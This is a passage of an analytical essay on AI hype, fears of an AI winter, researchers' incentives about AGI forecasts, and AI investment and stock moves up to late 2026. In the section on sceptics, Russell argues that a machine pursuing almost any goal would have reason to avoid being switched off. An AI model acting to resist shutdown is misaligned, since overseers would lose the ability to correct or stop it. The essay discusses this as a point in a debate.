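Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who later ran AI research at Facebook, bluntly connected hype with AI winters. In late 2013, when Vicarious first announced that it could solve CAPTCHAs, he attacked the announcement online and wrote that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said that exaggerated claims lead funding agencies, investors and the public to think that machines as powerful as the brain are close. LeCun thought such machines were very far off, and that the disappointment could bring another winter.

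LeCun's warning depends on his forecast that AGI is distant. If he had thought it was about to arrive, he would have had little reason to expect disappointment. Someone could believe that AGI is ten years away and fear that funders will lose patience after five, but LeCun did not say that. Fear of an AI winter mostly makes sense for people who already think AGI is distant.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, was cautious about AGI but did not expect an AI winter. He compared worrying about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In late 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that there was hype, but that AI now produced too much real value to crash as it had before.

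The best evidence about researchers who were not famous comes from a master's dissertation at University College London, Sam Work's *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). Work interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain between June and August 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Most saw the boom as part of a cycle and expected researchers to drift back to universities once companies lost interest. An older academic who had been through "the rise and then the crash" wondered what they could do to "soften the landing on the other side of this thing."

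This is direct evidence that the memory of a crash was on a researcher's mind in these years, but only one of the 12 expressed such a worry. Work found the participants by asking interviewees to suggest others, and stressed that they were not a representative sample. The interviews were about careers in universities and companies, and the dissertation reports no estimates of when AGI would arrive. The academic was also asking what to do, and playing down AGI is only one possible response.

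Company researchers had less to fear from cuts to public grants. Several interviewees said a main benefit of working in industry was not having to raise funds, and one thought corporate money far exceeded even what the military would spend. LeCun and Hassabis worked for very rich companies. But one interviewee had returned to a university after a company laid off their entire research group, which had been full of machine-learning "superstars".

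### What neural-network researchers had been through

For *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) surveyed neural-network researchers in 35 countries by post in early 1990 and received 720 replies, a response rate of 38 percent. In the 1960s leading AI researchers had declared the perceptron, an early neural network, fundamentally flawed, and by the early 1970s perhaps only a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, several thousand did.

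Rappa and Debackere classed the quarter of respondents who had started earliest as "pioneers" and compared them with the rest. They looked more closely at 377 academics, of whom 95 were pioneers. In explaining why they had entered the field, pioneers gave more weight than the others did to its intellectual appeal, and less to leading researchers' opinions, other people's successes, the prospect of recognition and the availability of funding.

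If later entrants come partly for the money and the recent successes, they are presumably the most likely to leave when both end. A cut in funding could then shrink a field quickly, so fear of a winter is reasonable. The answers also suggest that people who stayed with neural networks through the lean years, such as Hinton and LeCun, did not readily adjust their views to please funders.

But the survey reached only people who were publishing on neural networks in 1988 and 1989, so it missed anyone who had started early and given up. The respondents were also recalling their motives, sometimes many years later, and intellectual fascination is a more attractive answer than money. Rappa and Debackere did not ask whether the pioneers were cautious in public, so their results are only indirect evidence about the fear of a winter.

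A government study from the same years combined caution with a request for money. About 2,000 people attended a neural-network meeting in San Diego in the summer of 1987, just as confidence in expert systems was fading. DARPA then commissioned a review of the field, and the review's panels heard about 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The result was MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Its director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, had worked on neural networks since around 1960. He wrote in his overview that "hype and extravagant claims" cast "a dark shadow" over the field and made its work controversial among scientists.

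Widrow thought neural networks attracted hype because researchers talked about modelling the brain and building computers from brain-like parts. He considered their work serious, but wanted them to prove its worth by solving important problems better than other methods could. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the panels three questions that they repeated throughout the study: what good are neural networks, how do you know, and how well would other techniques do the same job?

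The people behind the study were optimistic about the technology. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored it, wrote in the foreword that he personally expected neural networks to provide "the next major advance in computing technology". According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, the study suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years.

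This combination was not dishonest. Funders whom expert systems had just disappointed had good reason to trust a sober applicant more than an excited one. But because caution can help win funding, sober language doesn't prove that a researcher is disinterested. Widrow's caution was also mainly about what neural networks had shown so far. A researcher could share it and still expect a great deal from them eventually, as Lupo did.

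### The charge of denial

Some researchers, such as Ng in his comparison with Mars, stressed AGI's distance to argue that nobody needed to worry about it yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called much of this argument from his own colleagues "denial" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019).

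Russell had heard some AI researchers argue, for instance, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for concern. A report from AI100, a long-term study of the field, surprised him most. It said that a "race of superhuman robots" was not on the horizon and "probably" not even possible, but gave no argument for this. Russell thought it strange to defend AI by saying that it would never reach its goals. He suspected that the main reason was tribalism, an instinct to protect the field from what seemed like an attack.

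He offered this as a suspicion, without private letters or interviews to support it. The AI100 sentence is also less sweeping than he made it sound, since it mentions robots "in the movies" and may refer only to those. Tribalism also differs from strategy, because people who defend their group against a critic usually believe what they are saying.

Russell had a stronger argument against Ng's conclusion. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing, because when to begin depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. This is not an objection to Ng's estimate, since a person can accept that AGI is decades away and still think that work on its risks should begin now, as Russell did.

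The same disagreement had come up three years earlier over a survey by Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", and about another quarter said never. He called anything beyond 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and said the result showed that experts did not consider AI a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected that Etzioni had never asked about threats. Russell was worried, but because he had answered "more than 25 years", his response was counted as evidence that he wasn't.

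In his November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, to Donald Trump. But he maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and that his survey had supplied some. That is a fair demand, though his data were about when superintelligence might arrive and did not address the danger his headline was about.

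Other sceptics had arguments that did not depend on how far away AGI was. LeCun said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to Russell that discussions of superhuman AI suffer from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence." Her objection has nothing to do with funding, and anyone can judge it without knowing her motives.

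### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, examined the question of motive more systematically in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He called scepticism "politicized" when people express it publicly for a purpose other than improving understanding. His main model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt that smoking causes cancer to avoid regulation. AI companies could do the same if rules threatened their profits. Baum also described a less familiar form, in which academics play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding.

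Baum found hints of both, but no organised campaign. One hint of the academic kind was a 2018 text by the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who derided beliefs about superintelligence and told readers to marvel instead at the skill of the people building AI. This shows professional pride, but it is weak evidence that Bentley was thinking about grants. Baum also wrote that much of the scepticism seemed to be honest debate.

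Baum also saw less reason for this behaviour in 2018 than in earlier decades. AI researchers had plenty of job offers and the boom was based largely on real accomplishments, so they had little need to defend the field's value. He made an exception for people who had lived through earlier busts. This fits Work's interviews, in which the only person who wanted to soften a downturn was an older academic, though one interviewee is too few to confirm a pattern.

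Critics of superintelligence talk could have quite different concerns. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's book in Physics Today, complained that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about present problems such as unjust algorithms. A critic with this complaint has no obvious wish to protect AI companies, and may well want more regulation than they do.

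### Answering the headlines

Researchers were often responding to press coverage. Their public complaints about media hype have been traced back to at least the 1980s, and the DARPA study reproduced a page of 1987 headlines, including one about "Neurocomputers That Learn". In 2016, Etzioni disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many points, but he said they agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

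This probably explains some of the tone researchers took in 2018. When a reporter asks about killer robots, a scientist will say that nothing like that is coming soon, and may sound more certain than in a seminar. The answer can be sincere and still give readers a poor idea of the scientist's full range of estimates.

### Were anonymous estimates shorter?

If researchers exaggerated AGI's distance for strategic reasons, their anonymous estimates should give earlier dates than their public ones, because nobody can accuse an unnamed person of hype. The best test would be to ask many researchers the same question, using one definition of AGI, and randomly choose who has to sign their answer. The surveys of the period had other purposes, so only a rough comparison is possible.

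Forecasts given in confidence don't support the suspicion that many researchers privately believed AGI was close. Respondents to the confidential 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds of human-level machines only by 2061. Martin Ford collected 18 dates in 2018, and the 16 given anonymously average about 2097. One of those anonymous dates was 2036, however, so a few leading researchers may have been more hopeful than their public remarks suggested.

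The comparison is weakest on the public side because many of the cautious public statements, including Hassabis's, included no date. Private estimates occasionally become public. According to Physics Today, Russell gave a date for superintelligence off the record and somebody leaked it to the press. He had said that it would probably come within his children's lifetime. That is consistent with the "more than 25 years" he gave Etzioni, so in this case, at least, the private view was no bolder than the public one.

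Anonymity also can't remove every strategic motive. Respondents know the press will report the survey's average, so someone worried about hype could name a late date to make the average later, although one answer among 352 would hardly change it.

A bigger difficulty is that past winters may have changed what researchers believed. Baum thought the last winter had made many computer scientists doubt superintelligence because building it had proved so much harder than they expected. They then trained the next generation. A student whose professors had all seen ambitious promises fail might sincerely predict too late a date for AGI, and would give the same date whether or not the answer was anonymous. The anonymous answers are therefore good evidence against a widely shared but hidden belief that AGI was near, but much weaker evidence about whether the memory of winters made researchers' sincere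 estimates too late or made them reluctant to name dates in public.

### How promises attract support

Researchers may have reasons to play down AGI, but they also have reasons to exaggerate it. These are a main subject of the sociology of expectations, a field developed by Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and others. An "expectation" in this field is a current view of what a technology will be able to do. Expectations influence what happens. A bold one attracts money and students, the resulting work makes the technology more plausible, and competitors join in to avoid being left behind.

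Van Lente emphasised that a promise becomes a requirement once people accept it. A funder who pays for a program that understands speech will ask to see one. The researchers then have to deliver it or promise something even better for next time, which is how Moravec described proposals to DARPA in the 1970s.

Expectations can also differ between a research group, its field and the wider society. Work cites case studies in which disappointment at one of these levels did not lead people at the others to withdraw support. For example, investors may keep backing robotics after a start-up's robot fails. The hype-disappointment cycle can therefore oversimplify events. Yet Work found that machine-learning researchers generally accepted it as an account of their own field. Someone who expects a crash may try to soften it, or may raise as much money as possible before it comes.

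The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered an explanation for why researchers are often more cautious than their backers, which he called the certainty trough. He argued that people who produce technical knowledge see its uncertainties up close, while those who are committed to a technology but one step removed from the work have the fewest doubts. By this account, a scientist may sound more cautious than an investor because the scientist sees the program's failures firsthand.

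### A shared risk

An invented example combines the incentives to exaggerate with the fear of a winter. Suppose a field has 50 research groups. A group that makes a bold claim gains 1 unit of funding but adds 0.001 to the probability of a winter, which would cost every group 100 units.

The group that makes the claim gains 1 unit and loses 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 units, on average, so it comes out 0.9 ahead. But all 50 groups bear the added risk. Together they lose 50 × 0.1, or 5 units, which leaves the field 4 units worse off. If every group makes a bold claim, the chance of a winter rises by 0.05. Each group then gains 1 unit and loses 5 on average, so all would have done better by staying modest.

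With a gain of $b$ from the claim, an added probability $p$, a loss of $L$ per group and $n$ groups, this problem arises whenever

$$pL<b<npL$$

In the example, 0.1 < 1 < 5. The result resembles overfishing, where each boat keeps all of its extra catch but shares the damage with everyone else.

So even when the fear of a winter is justified, an ordinary group has little selfish reason to be modest, because holding back loses it 1 unit and saves it only 0.1. This counts against the idea that researchers played down AGI to protect their own funding, since those who thought only of their own funding would more often have played it up.

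Famous researchers are in a different position because more people listen to them. If a claim by someone like Hassabis added 0.02 to the chance of a winter, his own group would lose 2 units, twice what it gained. A researcher whose criticism prevents one bold claim elsewhere saves their own group 0.1 units and gives up nothing. LeCun's attack on Vicarious fits this pattern, as does Drew McDermott's appeal for self-discipline in 1984. Both men could also have cared about the field, or about the truth, without doing any such calculation.

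### Why nearness began to pay

In 2025 and 2026, several heads of AI companies told the public that AGI was near. The evidence had changed a great deal since 2018, and researchers with no company to promote had also come to expect AGI sooner, but the rewards for making bold claims had grown too.

In 2018 DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory depended on parent companies that made their money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic later had to raise enormous sums from outside investors to pay for training and computing. A modest change in an investor's belief about AGI can more than triple what a company is worth to that investor. In a made-up example, an investor thinks a company will be worth $10 billion as an ordinary software business and $1 trillion if it builds AGI. The company's expected value is about $30 billion at a 2 percent chance of AGI and $109 billion at a 10 percent chance.

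In the shared-risk example, this amounts to a larger $b$. If a bold claim brings in 20 units instead of 1, the gain exceeds even the collective loss of 5, so the field as a whole benefits on average. Fear of a winter would then do little to restrain anyone.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a harsher account. He defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation in a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. Deep hype can therefore keep attracting money for years, whereas ordinary hype soon meets its deadline. Drawing on van Lente and others, he adds that broad promises survive disappointment better than narrow ones because their supporters can reinterpret them. Supporters can change what they mean by "AGI" after a setback, for example, but a translation program that doesn't work has plainly failed.

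His argument describes the financial incentive well, but it is theoretical and relies on public statements and documents. These can show that promises of AGI help raise money, but not that the people making the promises disbelieve them. The account also fits some promises better than others. Altman's early-2024 estimate of about five years could be proved wrong within a few years, at least if people first agree on a definition of AGI.

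### Warnings from the companies themselves

The same leaders also warn that the technology may be dangerous. Such warnings can serve a commercial motive, even though few companies advertise the harm their product could do. Leaders who warn that a system may become too powerful to control are also telling investors that it will be powerful. The warning can also make their company look responsible. Baum foresaw this in 2018, when he compared it to "greenwashing", in which polluters advertise their concern for the environment.

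Warnings can also affect regulation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that governments in several countries have focused on speculative future systems. A company might prefer this focus to strict rules about the products it already sells. But a government that takes the warnings seriously may restrict the research on which the company's value depends.

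There is also good evidence that these researchers mean what they say. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy debates often treat talk of AGI as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Shane Legg published his 2028 estimate for AGI in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up with no product to sell. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about intelligent machines decades before anyone could invest in an AGI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, so his warnings are hard to explain as promotion of his employer.

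None of this makes the leaders' dates accurate. People who spend years building something and own shares in it can easily become overconfident without lying. In the confidential AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, much later than the dates several company heads gave for AGI. Promotion could explain this gap, but so could definitions, since HLMI is the more demanding standard. Company heads also see unreleased systems that most survey respondents do not. A confidential survey of the companies' own technical staff, using their employers' definitions, would be more informative.

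In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AGI was near and called for restraint. He wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

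Sincere worry about a shared danger would explain the call for a coordinated slowdown, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals and removes only part of the risk. But a leader who mainly wanted to appear responsible could make the same appeal, since the company wouldn't have to slow down until the others agreed. A leading company might even benefit if a common pace kept its competitors from catching up.

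The commitment on evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else. Outsiders working inside the company may find problems that it would rather keep private. How much Anthropic gives up will depend on what these evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and on whether the company delays a profitable model when they object.

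## The AI winter predicted in 2018, and AI funding since

Many researchers worried about an AI winter in 2018, but Filip Piekniewski, who worked on computer vision, thought one was already on the way. In a blog post at the end of May, *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he admitted that little had changed on the surface. The NIPS conference was still oversold, and company press releases were still full of AI. He based his forecast on less obvious signs, most of which can be checked against what people knew at the time.

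### Piekniewski's evidence

Piekniewski thought results had become less exciting, with nothing breathtaking from DeepMind since AlphaGo Zero. Even that program, he said, had needed an "obscene" amount of computing and worked only for games. But AlphaGo Zero was only seven months old, and AlphaZero had appeared since. He was also looking mainly at vision and games, while the more important changes were happening in language. The transformer was almost a year old. In early 2018 two methods, ULMFiT and ELMo, had shown that a network could learn from plain text first and then reuse that learning for other language tasks. That autumn, Google built BERT on the same idea.

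Another sign, for him, was that leading researchers had gone quiet. He counted Andrew Ng's tweets:

| Year | Ng's tweets per day |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.413 |
| 2014 | 0.605 |
| 2015 | 0.320 |
| 2016 | 0.802 |
| 2017 | 0.668 |
| 2018, to 24 May | 0.263 |

This is very weak evidence. The last figure represents about 38 tweets, and Ng had tweeted almost as little in 2015, just before his busiest year. He had also left Baidu in 2017 and was starting several companies.

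Piekniewski also noticed that prominent researchers were meeting government officials in Canada and France, and that LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist. He concluded that the big companies were losing interest and that researchers were looking for their next grants. But the meetings are better explained by growing interest in AI. Canada had announced a national AI programme in 2017 and France one worth €1.5 billion in March 2018, so researchers had new public money to discuss.

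His argument about scaling was much more serious. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and he guessed that the largest models of 2018 had at least 1,000 times as many. He asked whether they were 1,000 times as capable, or even 100 times. Using the chart from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, he pointed out that image recognition had improved little once models used more than roughly ten times AlexNet's computing. The largest projects on the chart were game programs, which could make their own training data. He concluded that extra computing was of little use without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply that much.

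He was right that returns diminish. A team at Baidu had measured this six months earlier, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. They found that the error $\varepsilon$ fell with the number of training examples $m$ roughly as

$$\varepsilon(m)=\alpha m^{-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ was between about 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply the data by $2^{1/\beta}$. That is about 7 times as much data when $\beta$ is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07. Predicting the next word in a text was at the expensive end.

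But the curve did not flatten within the range the team could test, except where a model was too small or the remaining errors were unavoidable. Progress in image recognition appeared to have stalled on Piekniewski's chart partly because programs already made few mistakes on the standard test and had little room to improve. He also overlooked ordinary text, a supply of data as large as any simulator's.

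### Self-driving cars in 2018

Piekniewski considered self-driving cars the biggest blow to deep learning, and his evidence was best on this point. Tesla had sold customers a full self-driving option that did not exist yet, and its promised drive across the United States had not happened. California requires companies to report "disengagements", the occasions when a test driver has to take over. Nvidia's car could not drive ten miles without one.

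Nvidia was an unflattering choice. Waymo's reports to the same regulator work out at about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017. But Waymo had already reached about 5,100 in 2016, so Piekniewski was right that the figures of the time showed no exponential improvement. (The number roughly doubled in 2018.)

He gave most weight to the accident in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He was struck that the system spent several seconds trying to classify what was ahead when it should simply have avoided it. People avoid obstacles with fast reflexes and explain their actions afterwards, and he thought researchers neither measured such skills nor trained machines for them.

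According to the investigators' preliminary report, the system did switch between classifying what it had detected as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. But 1.3 seconds before the impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the human operator, whom the system did not warn. So the crash resulted partly from a failure of perception and partly from a decision by Uber. The investigators' final report, in 2019, gave Piekniewski's view somewhat more support, because it found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

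Piekniewski gave no date and said he had no idea how deep the winter would be. He compared it to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. A forecast this open-ended can hardly be proved wrong, but he also wrote that the winter would come "perhaps sooner rather than later" and described it in his title as well on its way. He stayed critical in later posts such as *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (2019) and *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021), which returned to his main example, self-driving cars.

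### Marcus's warning and the replies

Marcus had given a more careful, conditional warning in January 2018, in the same paper that listed deep learning's ten limits. He wrote that the whole field could suffer a sharp downturn in popularity and funding if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or never reached full autonomy after so many promises. He also thought that executives who were investing heavily might be disappointed by how badly programs understood language. His example was M, which Facebook launched in 2015 as a general-purpose assistant and then cut back to a few well-defined tasks.

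Marcus blamed Ng, among others, for raising expectations. Ng had written in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Marcus objected that people understand sentences and make sense of unfamiliar scenes within a second, and that machines could do neither reliably.

Ng answered talk of winter by pointing to AI's economic value, and he liked to say that the field had come through its winters into an "eternal spring". This doesn't conflict with Marcus's technical points, because a program that ranks advertisements slightly better can earn a lot of money without understanding a sentence. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, responded on technical grounds, complaining on Twitter that Marcus had barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments,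 such as translation.

The debate continued in the press for about two years. In January 2020 the BBC asked in a headline whether researchers were "on the cusp of an 'AI winter'", and Marcus told the BBC that people were increasingly realising how limited current techniques were. In June 2020 *The Economist* published an article on how an understanding of AI's limitations was "starting to sink in". OpenAI had released the GPT-3 paper about two weeks earlier.

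### AI investment from 2017 to 2026

Totals for "AI investment" are hard to compare across these years because some include mergers, while others cover only start-ups or only data centres. The table instead gives capital expenditure for one company, Alphabet, because its accounts use the same measure throughout, it owns both Google and DeepMind, and it spent heavily in the whole period. The figures up to 2025 come from its annual reports. The last figure is planned spending, which SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026.

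| Year | Alphabet's capital expenditure, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 13.2 |
| 2018 | 25.1 |
| 2019 | 23.5 |
| 2020 | 22.3 |
| 2021 | 24.6 |
| 2022 | 31.5 |
| 2023 | 32.3 |
| 2024 | 52.5 |
| 2025 | 91.4 |
| 2026 (plan) | 195–205 |

The money also paid for offices and for servers unrelated to AI. The 2018 figure, for example, includes $2.4 billion for a building in New York. But Alphabet's spending almost doubled that year, which would have made it an odd exception if large companies had been quietly withdrawing from AI, as Piekniewski suspected.

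Spending then fell 11 percent over two years but stayed well above its 2017 level. Someone who expected a winter could have taken the decline as confirmation. Rapid growth started only in 2024, after ChatGPT's release, so most of the increase came from a development that neither side in the 2018 debate had predicted.

Investment in private AI companies fell to $91.9 billion in 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index, down 26.7 percent from the year before and the first fall in a decade. Interest rates were rising and technology shares had dropped. Hardly anyone remembers this as an AI winter, because ChatGPT came out that November and investors returned. If language models had taken three more years to become useful, people might now say a winter began in 2022.

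### What language models changed

Training on text removed the shortage of data that Piekniewski had described. The network predicts the next word of a passage, and the text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Earlier language networks had mostly processed a passage one word at a time, which left much of a modern chip idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which made it practical to train on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments.

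Piekniewski had asked whether a network 1,000 times the size of AlexNet would be qualitatively better, and answered "Apparently not". GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about 2,900 times the size of AlexNet and could translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. It was a language model, so it did not refute his claim about image networks, but he was wrong to generalise from vision.

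Useful products also mattered. Before 2022, deep learning made money mostly behind the scenes, in search, advertising, translation and speech recognition. Language models later became products that people pay for directly. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The expert systems business never reached that size, even adjusted for inflation.

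### Why disappointing cars did not sink AI

Marcus's condition largely came true, but the general downturn he had feared did not follow. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and General Motors later gave up theirs.

Part of the explanation is that the losses fell on only some of the companies funding AI. Car makers and Uber paid for much of the work, and when they stopped, Google still needed better search ranking and Facebook still needed to recommend posts. In the 1980s, by contrast, thousands of companies had bought roughly the same product, so they could all be disappointed at about the same time.

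The failures were also spread over several years, and their timing was lucky for AI. Ford's Argo AI closed about five weeks before ChatGPT appeared. General Motors gave up on Cruise during an enormous investment boom, when investors who had lost interest in self-driving cars could keep their money in AI by moving it to language models. Meanwhile, Waymo was carrying paying passengers, so the technology had taken longer and cost more than people expected, but it had not failed outright.

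Marcus was probably right that a famous failure can damage a whole field, but he underestimated how many separate uses deep learning already had. A failure in language, his other worry, might have been more likely to cause an AI winter. Companies have invested far more in language models than in driverless cars, and if those models had stayed as poor as Facebook's M, the executives Marcus described would have had much more to regret.

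### Who pays for AI now

| | 1970s | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | A few government agencies | Profitable technology companies | The same companies, along with lenders and new shareholders |
| Where the money came from | Public budgets | Mostly profits from advertising, software and retail | Profits, debt and share issues |
| What could stop it | A critical review, a new law, a new official | Falling profits or a change of strategy | Expensive credit, falling share prices, weak AI revenue |

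In 2018 Alphabet's operations brought in about $48 billion in cash, nearly twice its capital expenditure, so no outsider had to approve its AI budget. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's cash flow after investment was negative and getting worse. In one week in late October, SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, closed $40 billion of debt financing, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by issuing shares, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Microsoft still had positive cash flow, so borrowing is not always a sign of need.

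OpenAI depends much more on outside funding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, says the company has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) put its expected cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion and its reserves at $130 billion. At that rate the reserves would last almost three years, but the commitments imply that spending will rise.

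The companies also pay each other. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and lends to AI companies, which buy Nvidia's chips, as NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* explains. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on that maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no money came from outside the two companies. If the laboratory later fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

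These arrangements have made AI funding much larger than in the 1970s and less dependent on any one official. But many more things can now go wrong with it at once, including trouble in the bond market, which DARPA managers did not have to consider in 1975.

### The fall in AI shares

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026, and Nvidia's shares peaked the same day. The losses that followed were at first concentrated in technology. The index's technology sector fell 6.8 percent in October, its worst month since March 2025, while nine of the other sectors rose and the whole index lost less than 1 percent, according to CNA (2026). Alphabet fell about 12 percent on 29 October, its worst day on record. The technology sector fell 4.2 percent on 30 October alone, when Intel dropped nearly 29 percent.

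The worst week ended on 20 November. Several reports mixed up one-day and weekly falls, so the table lists them separately. Its figures come from two La Nación articles, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* and *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (both 2026). The Nasdaq Composite contains many technology companies and the Dow Jones relatively few.

| Index | 20 November only | Week to 20 November | Year to 20 November | Year to 4 December |
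|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −3.7% | −8.6% | +0.9% | +6.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.3% | −10.0% | −2.7% | +4.1% |
| Dow Jones | −1.9% | −8.0% | +0.2% | +5.6% |

Reports disagreed about whether this was the Nasdaq's worst week since March 2020. The index had also lost about 10 percent in one week of April 2025, so the answer depends on hundredths of a percentage point.

Shares in individual AI companies fell far more. Nvidia fell 14 percent on 20 November and was more than 40 percent below its October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). By 25 November, the memory-chip maker Micron was around 50 percent below its summer high and SanDisk was roughly 70 percent below its June record, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock falls another 5% as AMD, Broadcom and Micron shares slide*.

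Prices then recovered quickly. In *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, Troise (2026) called the week to 27 November the market's strongest in more than a year. The S&P 500 gained about 5.6 percent that week. AI shares fell again on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12.2 percent, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell (Los Angeles Times, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, 2026).

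### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public in the middle of the November sell-off. It had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but strong demand let it raise the price to $83 and the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) gives the total as $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company before fees and the rest to existing shareholders. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion with the extra shares its banks later sold, so Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever only if one excludes those extra shares.

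Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, including $10 billion each by Google and Nvidia. Several of the buyers sell chips or cloud computing to Anthropic, so this part of the sale is weaker evidence of independent confidence than the public part.

On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at $97, a gain of 17 percent. They fell 8.5 percent the next day and at one point dropped below the $83 offer price, but by 3 December they were 45 percent above it. The overall rise suggests that investors had not given up on AI. More likely, they were choosing companies they expected to be profitable over those they did not, as some people on Wall Street told Ma. Anthropic's cash flow had turned positive in the first half of the year, while Alphabet's was falling.

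### Interest rates, elections and Nvidia

Commentators gave several explanations for the fall, and the dates help in judging them.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, and investors expected another increase in December. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance and reduce what distant profits are worth today. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 at an interest rate of 5 percent and about $56 at 6 percent.

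This pressure was real but not large enough to explain losses of 40 percent. A hypothetical company that borrowed $10 billion for chips and repaid it in equal instalments over five years would pay about $2.31 billion a year at 5 percent interest and about $2.50 billion at 8 percent. An increase of three percentage points would therefore raise its annual payments by about 8 percent, and a modest error in its revenue forecast would hurt it more. AI and technology shares also led the market in September, the month of the first rate increase. On 20 November itself, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell as frightened investors bought them. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* quoted Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI as saying that "AI stress is not mostly due to the Fed", though he thought it no coincidence that the stress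 came while rates were rising.

The US midterm elections on 3 November gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress. Candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won at the federal and state level, and Democrats won governorships in states important for that construction, including Texas. Before the vote, economists at Oxford Economics thought a nationwide pause on new data centres was unlikely and expected state and local governments to have more influence. The fall began four weeks before the elections, so they cannot have started it, though investors may have expected the result.

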